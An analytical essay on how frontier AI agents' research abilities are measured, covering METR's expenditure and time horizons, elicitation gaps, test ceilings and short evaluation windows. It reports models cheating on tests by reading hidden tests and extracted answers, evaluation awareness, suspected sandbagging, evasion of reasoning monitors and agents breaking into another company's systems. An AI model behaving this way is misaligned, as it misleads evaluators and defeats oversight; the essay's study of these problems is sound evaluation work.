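Hours are a poor way to compare people and agents, because an agent may use dozens of chips during an hour that a person spends thinking. METR therefore proposed comparing them by cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a task is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only on budgets below that horizon.

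METR estimated how much human labor each 1% improvement took on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contributors had reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two of the most active contributors estimated that six of their entries, worth a combined 9.8%, had taken around 140 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every entry from the code and discussions, which gave 10 hours per 1%. For the six entries, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, and correcting for this gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

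Six agents, each with a different model, then started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each had 32 H100s and up to $10,000 to spend over five days, including the cost of the chips. METR re-ran their claimed improvements at least 40 times to separate real gains from luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real gains, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

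Opus 4.8 has the highest figure. After it had spent $3,300, its speed-up was about 1.3%, an improvement that also costs about $3,300 when people make it. Its final speed-up was around 1.5%. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun, so it concluded that agents working alone had hardly affected progress.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

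| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8's horizon varies by a factor of 120, and its lead over GPT-5.5 disappears in the first row. The $14,400 is more than METR planned to spend on any run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing further. The human cost could easily be higher than $2,500, because the estimate leaves out the published research that inspired some entries and much of the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas. The final speed-up, 1.5%, doesn't depend on these assumptions and is probably the more useful number.

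The test may also have been too hard on the agents. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more efficient scaffold would have made them much less expensive, though it doubts that this would have changed the horizons dramatically. The starting record already included work by other agents, which may have found the easiest improvements. The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which leaves out Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. However, the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

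Opus 4.8 looks much better in Prime Intellect's test than in METR's, reducing the number of training steps by 8%. The starting point probably explains most of the difference. Prime Intellect's agents began with a standard script that people had already shown how to improve by a fifth, while METR's began with the product of two years of competition. Frontier AI companies have heavily optimised their training code, so METR's starting point seems closer to what an agent would face at one.

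An expenditure horizon exists only while people get better returns on large budgets than the agent does. If the agent outperformed people at every budget, the two curves would never cross. METR notes that if this were true throughout frontier AI R&D, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research, including those in several developers' safety policies.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in an evaluation and the best score anyone could have obtained from the same model. Nobody knows the best possible score, so evaluators can measure only part of the gap, by improving the set-up and seeing how much the score rises.

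Giving an agent more memory can raise its score. On 42 of ByteDance's tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. After 12 hours the difference was still 4.4 points, even though the agent could save notes and files in both cases. Both differences are larger than the 2.9 points between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks, so changing one setting can affect the score as much as choosing between two leading models.

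The evidence that scaffolds matter is less clear. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap in the optimiser speedrun with Prime Intellect's scaffold, which let it build and reuse its own research tools, and 46% with the Kimi Code scaffold. That difference of 44 steps is no more than one would expect between two runs with the same scaffold. METR had the impression that agents ran slightly more ambitious experiments when they could use several machines in parallel, but it did not test this formally.

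Some of the most useful help is very simple. Agents often declare a task finished before they have tried very hard, so METR's scaffold nudged them to continue until they had used a large number of tokens. Without such a nudge, an agent given five days may stop after five hours, and the evaluation will measure only those five hours of work.

More resources do not always help. A few runs with models such as Fable 5 gave similar results at high and maximum reasoning effort. Prime Intellect also found, in only a few runs, that agents seemed slightly more creative without access to research papers.

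Small shortcomings in a test set-up can together cause a large underestimate of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate in *Frontier Lag* that if nine aspects of a set-up each allow a model to show 95% of its ability, and the losses multiply, the test captures only 63% of that ability (0.95⁹). At 90% each, it captures 39%. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since strength in one aspect can compensate for weakness in another.

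They also searched for academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. These papers are not AI R&D evaluations, and safety teams at AI companies presumably take more care. But a reader can't estimate a test's elicitation gap without knowing such basic settings.

Small budgets probably understate models' abilities more as models improve. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped making progress early, so a larger budget would have helped them little. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. An evaluator who capped each model's budget at a few hundred dollars would have seen only a small part of the difference between the generations.

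ByteDance's results support the same conclusion. On 18 tasks, models released between September 2025 and April 2026 scored similarly on their first submission, averaging about 7 points. Over the next two hours, GPT-5.5 improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had released 221 days earlier. The researchers chose these tasks because the first scores were similar, so first attempts can be more informative on other tasks. Still, the results show that newer models can be much faster at learning from feedback without being noticeably better on their first attempt.

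### Whether large budgets are realistic

People often object that nobody would use an agent with such a large budget. By METR's figures, Opus 4.8 achieved a 1.5% speed-up with up to $10,000 of spending. The same speed-up would have cost about $3,750 in human labour, so a company would have done better to hire a person. If the cost of a run rose faster than the length of the tasks agents can complete, record scores would increasingly come from uneconomical runs.

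So far, most agent work seems to cost far less than human work. Redwood Research estimates that, on tasks where frontier models succeed half the time, they cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and says this share has not risen as models have improved. If so, an evaluator could spend about 30 times as much on a run before it cost as much as human work. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because the speedrun requires many experiments on expensive chips and starts from code that people have already optimised. Redwood's estimate does suggest that a typical evaluation budget is more likely to be unrealistically small than unrealistically large.

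AI research also differs from most work because a company can reuse a good result. A method that makes training 1% cheaper saves $1 million on a $100 million training run, and saves money again on the next one. Spending $10,000 or even $100,000 to find it would be sensible, provided it works on large models. Some discoveries from the speedrun do, such as the Muon optimiser, which AI developers have since adopted widely. The agents' discoveries seem less valuable, since the maintainer described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

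The right budget therefore depends on the claim being tested. To show that agents are replacing researchers today, an evaluator should spend no more on the agents than the researchers would cost. To show that a model could not greatly speed up AI research, the evaluator has to match what a well-funded AI company might spend on its most valuable problems, with some allowance for falling prices. Reporting the score at several budgets serves both purposes and shows whether the agent was still improving when the money ran out.

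## Test ceilings, cheating and withheld performance

Once an agent solves every task in a test, a larger budget can't raise its score. METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, ran into this problem in early 2026. A few months later, it gave three very different results for one model, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### How METR measures a time horizon

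A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps:

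1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates instead.
2. The agent makes six attempts at each task, for about 1,000 runs in total.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
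4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12.0 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The resulting curve predicts a success rate of 98% on a one-minute task, 66% on a four-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. It also implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, explaining that measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks and would be more sensitive to broken tasks.

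A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

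### Criticism of the tasks and the human times

The writer Nathan Witkin thinks METR's measure tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. In *Against the METR graph*, he objects to the tasks, possible memorisation and the way METR timed people.

METR listed five ways its tasks differ from real work: all of them can be scored by a computer, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. METR also rated how "messy", and so how realistic, each longer task was. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result.

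METR concedes most of this. It says that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) called the narrow range of tasks an important limitation, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other domains.

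Witkin's point about memorisation concerns HCAST, which supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which a model may have seen in training. Of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, Witkin could identify 35. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would inflate the measured horizons by an unknown amount, because they would help on only some tasks. METR has since enlarged the suite, so these shares may have changed.

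He is most critical of METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR had 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks, or about three per task, mostly by people from its staff's professional network. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. If people took longer than they needed to, METR's estimates of task length are too high, and so are its estimates of the models' time horizons.

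The small sample is a weakness, but the objection about pay seems overstated, because METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. By Witkin's own description, someone earning $100 an hour on a task that averages four hours would get $200 for completing it and another $400 for being the fastest, while an extra hour of work would pay only $100. The incentive to go slowly applies mainly to people who don't expect to win the speed bonus.

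Errors in the human times also matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. If every task were really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by re-analysing the data. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable:

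- A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28–47%.

The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and recent progress would be faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

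*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Equal steps on METR's graph may therefore represent very different amounts of progress. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

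Measurements from inside AI companies offer a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives a higher rate, about 70% for a three-hour task, even though OpenAI's October agents were presumably stronger.

Part of this gap may arise because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers already know its code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes a specialist three hours could then be a 30-hour task on METR's scale. The Opus 4.6 curve gives a 37% success rate at that length, so the two results may be compatible.

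The essay argues that a factor of ten isn't enough. It calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. The essay makes a good case that people shouldn't apply METR's numbers directly to research inside AI companies, but its exact ratios are much less certain, because the benchmark horizons were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR.

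A reply to Witkin in Transformer argues that the graph is clearly somewhat informative, and that critics should make concrete predictions about how far it generalises. This seems right. The graph is good evidence that agents are improving quickly at self-contained software tasks, but much weaker evidence about how soon they could run a research department.

### When the long tasks run out

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose a test contains five tasks of 16 hours each, and β is fixed at 0.6. The horizon that best fits the results on those five tasks would be:

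| Tasks solved | Best-fitting horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 31 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 161 hours |
| 5 of 5 | No upper limit |

Each additional success multiplies the estimate by four or five. If the model solves all five tasks, a horizon of 1,000 hours fits the results better than one of 100 hours, and 10,000 hours fits better still. METR's calculation uses all its tasks, which makes the estimate more stable, but success on the short ones gives little information about how high the horizon might be.

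METR has never had many long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were one to four hours long, the range the best models moved through in 2025. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that many other curves also fit the data and produce an exponential trend. This addresses a concern about the logistic formula, but not the shortage of long tasks.

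METR's estimates also changed when it expanded its task suite. METR (2026) reported in January that the larger suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came close to the limit of the new suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026:

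| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4 hours) | 49 minutes (21–105 minutes) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6 hours) | 66 minutes (32–132 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6 hours) | 70 minutes (27–170 minutes) |

The upper end of the 50% interval is about four times the lower end for the two older models, and more than 11 times for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 11 is more than a year of progress. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

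The 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon, which falls well within the range of the test, rose by only 6%. This doesn't prove that the leap was a statistical accident, since Opus 4.6 may have improved mainly on long tasks. But it is a reason for caution, because the leap appears where the test is weakest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds that METR more often has to guess how long people would need for the long tasks. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but still concluded that her forecasts from January had been much too conservative.

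Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, exceeded the limit. METR added an early version to its tracker on May 8, 2026, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tracker's log showed no newer entry by early October, but METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee reports that the hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. A reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that most tasks longer than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. Turning them into something a computer can score would make them less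 like real work.

### New tests and how long they last

METR published an update with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and that measuring them is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. The update extends the scale, but the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, so it may rely more on the guesses that worried Cotra.

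A test can also avoid a ceiling by having no maximum score. A low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun was one of five tasks in METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). An agent can nearly always make training a little faster, so it is less likely to run out of things to do. But the gains get harder to find, and a small gain may then mean either that the agent is weak or that the code has little left to improve.

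OpenAI uses a similar mix. The commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists five tests from the system card for those models:

- finding out why one of OpenAI's own research experiments failed;
- writing a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip;
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model;
- improving an already-trained model within a fixed budget;
- building models for machine learning competitions.

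The test of diagnosing failed experiments has a ceiling because a model can eventually diagnose them all, while tests that measure speed have no fixed maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra made what the commentary calls a "huge jump" in reducing training time, and OpenAI placed it at the "High" threshold for self-improvement. It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. According to the commentary, the tests are too limited to give a complete picture but are adequate when combined with experience from using the model internally.

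New tests may quickly become too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Given those 12 successes, Astra's true success rate is probably above 78%, but the test doesn't show how much harder a network the model could break into. The institute said its results showed minimum capabilities.

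Tests made up of much simpler tasks can also become too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well the model does without first writing out its reasoning. It solved nearly all the tasks, so the researchers could give only a broad range for its 50% time horizon, from eight minutes to an hour. They had previously forecast a horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

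### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. The model obtained information about hidden tests in one task and extracted source code that detailed the expected answer in another.

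METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, and excluding runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The third figure is also far beyond the range the suite can measure.

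Each rule rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It cheats in five attempts, and in the other five it succeeds twice and fails three times.

| Rule | Success rate | Correct if, without cheating, the agent would have |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20% | failed all five runs |
| Leave out | 40% | succeeded as often as in its honest runs |
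| Success | 70% | succeeded in all five runs |

Counting runs with cheating as failures understates an agent's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding those runs overstates its ability if it cheats mainly when stuck, because the remaining runs are then mostly on tasks it finds easy. It seems fairly likely that agents cheat mainly when stuck, though METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

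Counting cheating as success will usually overstate research ability the most, because an exploit, like the Qbert bug, is useless outside the test. Evaluators count undetected cheating as success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

The usual scoring rule still seems the most sensible starting point for AI R&D. It is less suitable for showing that a model lacks an ability, because a developer might later train or instruct the same model to work honestly. Closing the loopholes and repeating the runs would give better evidence than any rescoring of the old ones.

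METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D, in a post that OpenAI had the right to review. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This inference is reasonable for a model close to its predecessors, but it would be much less reliable if capabilities jumped suddenly, because it partly assumes that the trend continues.

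### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes it look less capable. A model that sandbags only in tests must be able to recognise them, an ability called evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness does not imply sandbagging, because a model that recognises a test may still do its best, or even try harder than usual.

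A small amount of sandbagging could considerably shorten a model's measured time horizon. If a model with Opus 4.6's success curve deliberately failed a quarter of its runs at random, its 50% time horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 3.7, because it would succeed half the time only on tasks it could otherwise complete two thirds of the time. An evaluator might notice unexplained failures on very easy tasks, but if the model underperformed only on long ones, the result would look like an ordinary limit on its ability.

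There is good evidence of evaluation awareness in recent models. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. These observations don't establish how often awareness changed a score, or in which direction.

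The evidence of sandbagging is weaker. The commentary describes suspected sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, where some scores were slightly lower than the previous model's. Outside evaluators disagreed, with Sequitur Research finding large improvements and SecureBio finding a mixture of gains and losses. The commentary's explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested and was less inclined to do well, "whether or not that was a conscious choice".

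That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The evaluators used different tests, scores vary by chance, and training that improves one skill can weaken another. OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, which could affect biology tests in particular. The same model's ability to speed up training jumped, which is some evidence that it wasn't hiding its research skills in general, though this doesn't rule out that it held back a little.

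Evaluators can look for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, but this check may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that deep access to a developer's internal systems is needed to tell whether a model is misbehaving less or hiding it better.

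## What a short outside evaluation can establish

Outside evaluators rarely have that kind of access. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR had 10 business days to use the model, and only through an API, which let it send requests to the model on the company's computers. The length of this evaluation window limits what evaluators can find out, however large a budget each agent receives.

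### What has to fit into the window

An outside evaluator has at least seven things to do:

1. Set up access and check that the connection can handle the volume of requests.
2. Adapt the scaffold to the new model.
3. Run the tasks, some of which may take days.
4. Read the transcripts to find out why runs failed and whether successful ones involved cheating.
5. Repair faulty tasks and tools.
6. Repeat the affected runs.
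7. Write up the results and, in many cases, have the developer review the text.

Ten business days of access can be too short to repeat a five-day run. Suppose access starts on a Monday and setup takes two days. If the evaluators start a five-day run on Wednesday, it ends the following Monday. If they then find from the transcript that a broken tool held the agent back, a second run would end on Saturday, the day after access expires. Running ten copies of the agent in parallel would not have helped, because they would all have had the same broken tool.

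Limits on API use can also take up much of the evaluation window. Evaluators often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). A test with 1,000 runs of 5 million tokens each needs 5 billion tokens. At a million tokens per minute, that takes about three and a half days, or two weeks if four teams share the connection equally.

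Reading is also slow. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 21 working days to read 1,000 of them.

### Which steps evaluators cut first

An evaluator can't report anything without access and some finished runs, so it is easiest to save time on repeat runs, alternative scaffolds and careful reading. METR is unusually open about such gaps in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It tried two other scaffolds, and both seemed to do worse than its main one. But METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks as the main scaffold, and it had spent much less time refining one of them, so the result is weak evidence that no better scaffold exists.

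METR also read many failed runs, though they came from an earlier version of the model. Some runs failed because the tasks had ambiguous instructions or required tools the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR expected that removing other faults would raise it somewhat further, but warned that this procedure is biased because METR looked for faults only in failed runs.

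Evaluators can have AI agents do some of the reading, but the analysis is worse. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

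These shortcuts don't all bias the result in the same direction. A poorly adapted scaffold makes a model look weaker than it is, while an evaluator who reads too few transcripts may miss cheating and overrate the model. Skipping repeat runs mostly makes the result noisier.

A developer can also change the product after the test. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking in just six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Tests of research ability have the same weakness if a developer keeps training a model after giving evaluators a copy.

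### The record since 2023

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, including those on o1-preview (September 12, 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 27, 2025) and o3 and o4-mini (April 16, 2025). The other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. Six of the 15 appeared within eleven weeks in early 2025.

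The terms of four later tests show how access has varied:

| Model | Date | What METR had | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | The model, its written reasoning and assurances from OpenAI | METR did not verify the assurances |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | A pre-release version | Too few tasks that were long enough |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Cheating left no robust time horizon |
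| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | API access for 10 business days | A "preliminary" evaluation with five tasks |

METR had an informative task for evaluating Mythos Preview but limited means of measuring how far the model's ability extended. The task came from an unpublished machine learning project. According to an unofficial online summary titled *METR*, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the project's five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with these insights, test them and implement them. The summary also mentions weak judgement about ideas, overconfident conclusions and time constraints. Only five of the 228 tasks in the time-horizon suite were meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

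When METR evaluated Opus 5.5, it asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Testing the model can help answer the first question, but the second depends on information from the company's records and staff.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the company had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and describes external testing as consistent with that assessment. But METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify claims about any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the system card could easily think METR's test was stronger confirmation than it was.

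The release date seems to be the deadline for outside evaluations. METR's summary and Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), both appeared on September 22. In July, some testers told Axios that they were getting much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. These accounts come from a few people, and no published figures show how much the typical window has shrunk.

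### What a negative result is worth

When a test finds no dangerous ability, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the ability was before the test, how often the test detects it in models that have it, and how often the test raises a false alarm.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models could dramatically speed up AI research. A short test detects 40% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others, so it misses 180 capable models and correctly clears 665 of the remaining 700. Of the 845 models that pass, 180 are capable, so a pass lowers the probability that a model has this dangerous ability only from 30% to about 21%.

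A better test that detects 90% of capable models misses only 30. Of the 695 models that pass, about 4% are capable. In general, with a prior probability p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

P(capable | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The prior makes a large difference:

| Probability before the test | After passing a test that detects 40% | After passing a test that detects 90% |
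|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 4% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

A weak test is much better at showing that a model is capable than at showing that it isn't. In the first example, the test flags 120 capable models and 35 others, so a positive result raises the probability that a model is capable from 30% to 77%.

Several weak tests can be as informative as one good test, but only if they fail for different reasons. If a model passes five independent tests that each detect 40% of capable models, the probability that it is capable also falls to about 4%, although about 23% of harmless models would trigger a false alarm on at least one of the five. If all five tests use the same inadequate scaffold, they may miss the same models, and the last four would then add almost no information.

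Nobody knows the detection rate of a real AI R&D test, because there is no collection of models known to be capable of AI R&D. Tests in other fields show that the rate can be low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark of a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

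Barnett and Thiergart conclude that even very thorough evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. They are right that no test can provide certainty, but a negative result is still evidence that a model lacks a capability, as long as models with the capability are less likely to produce one than models without it. If the test is good and the capability was unlikely to begin with, a negative result can justify high confidence that it is absent. A short test makes a high detection rate hard to achieve and even harder to demonstrate.

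### The incremental argument

A low prior usually comes from experience with earlier models. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on such an argument, which had four steps:

1. GPT-5, which METR had assessed in August 2025, was not dangerous in the relevant ways, and modest further development of similar models was unlikely to change that.
2. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest development. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and nothing important had changed in its architecture, its training incentives or what it had access to.
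3. If the trend continued, the horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. METR's worst-case estimate for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.
4. Agents at that level were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, which is METR's definition of dangerous automation.

METR supports the last step by noting that people would still have to review the agents' code. If reviewing and correcting code takes 15% as long as writing it, even an agent that writes instantly can't make the work more than about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15). A tenfold speed-up would require agents so reliable that people hardly need to check their code. METR also notes that agents had tended to do worse in real work than on benchmarks.

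A short evaluation can compare two models more reliably than it can measure either one alone, because many errors affect both. When METR removed the seven problematic tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by 28%. The tasks had made both models look weaker without distorting the comparison. METR could also draw on existing experience with GPT-5, which people had by then been using for three months.

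The argument depends on GPT-5 having been safe, not just on METR having failed to find a dangerous ability. If both models had a dangerous ability that METR's scaffold could not bring out, the comparison would look just as reassuring. Experience with GPT-5 outside OpenAI reduces this concern but does not remove it, because OpenAI's researchers might be able to bring out abilities that customers cannot.

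It also assumes that the elicitation gap did not grow from one model to the next. This may not hold for later models, because they make better use of long runs and large budgets.

Small increases can also add up. An increase of 18%, like the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more than doubles the horizon if it happens five times. METR guarded against this by setting an absolute limit of 20 hours in addition to the comparison. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, for example from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power.

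Some of the evidence came from OpenAI. The company told METR, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model;
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.

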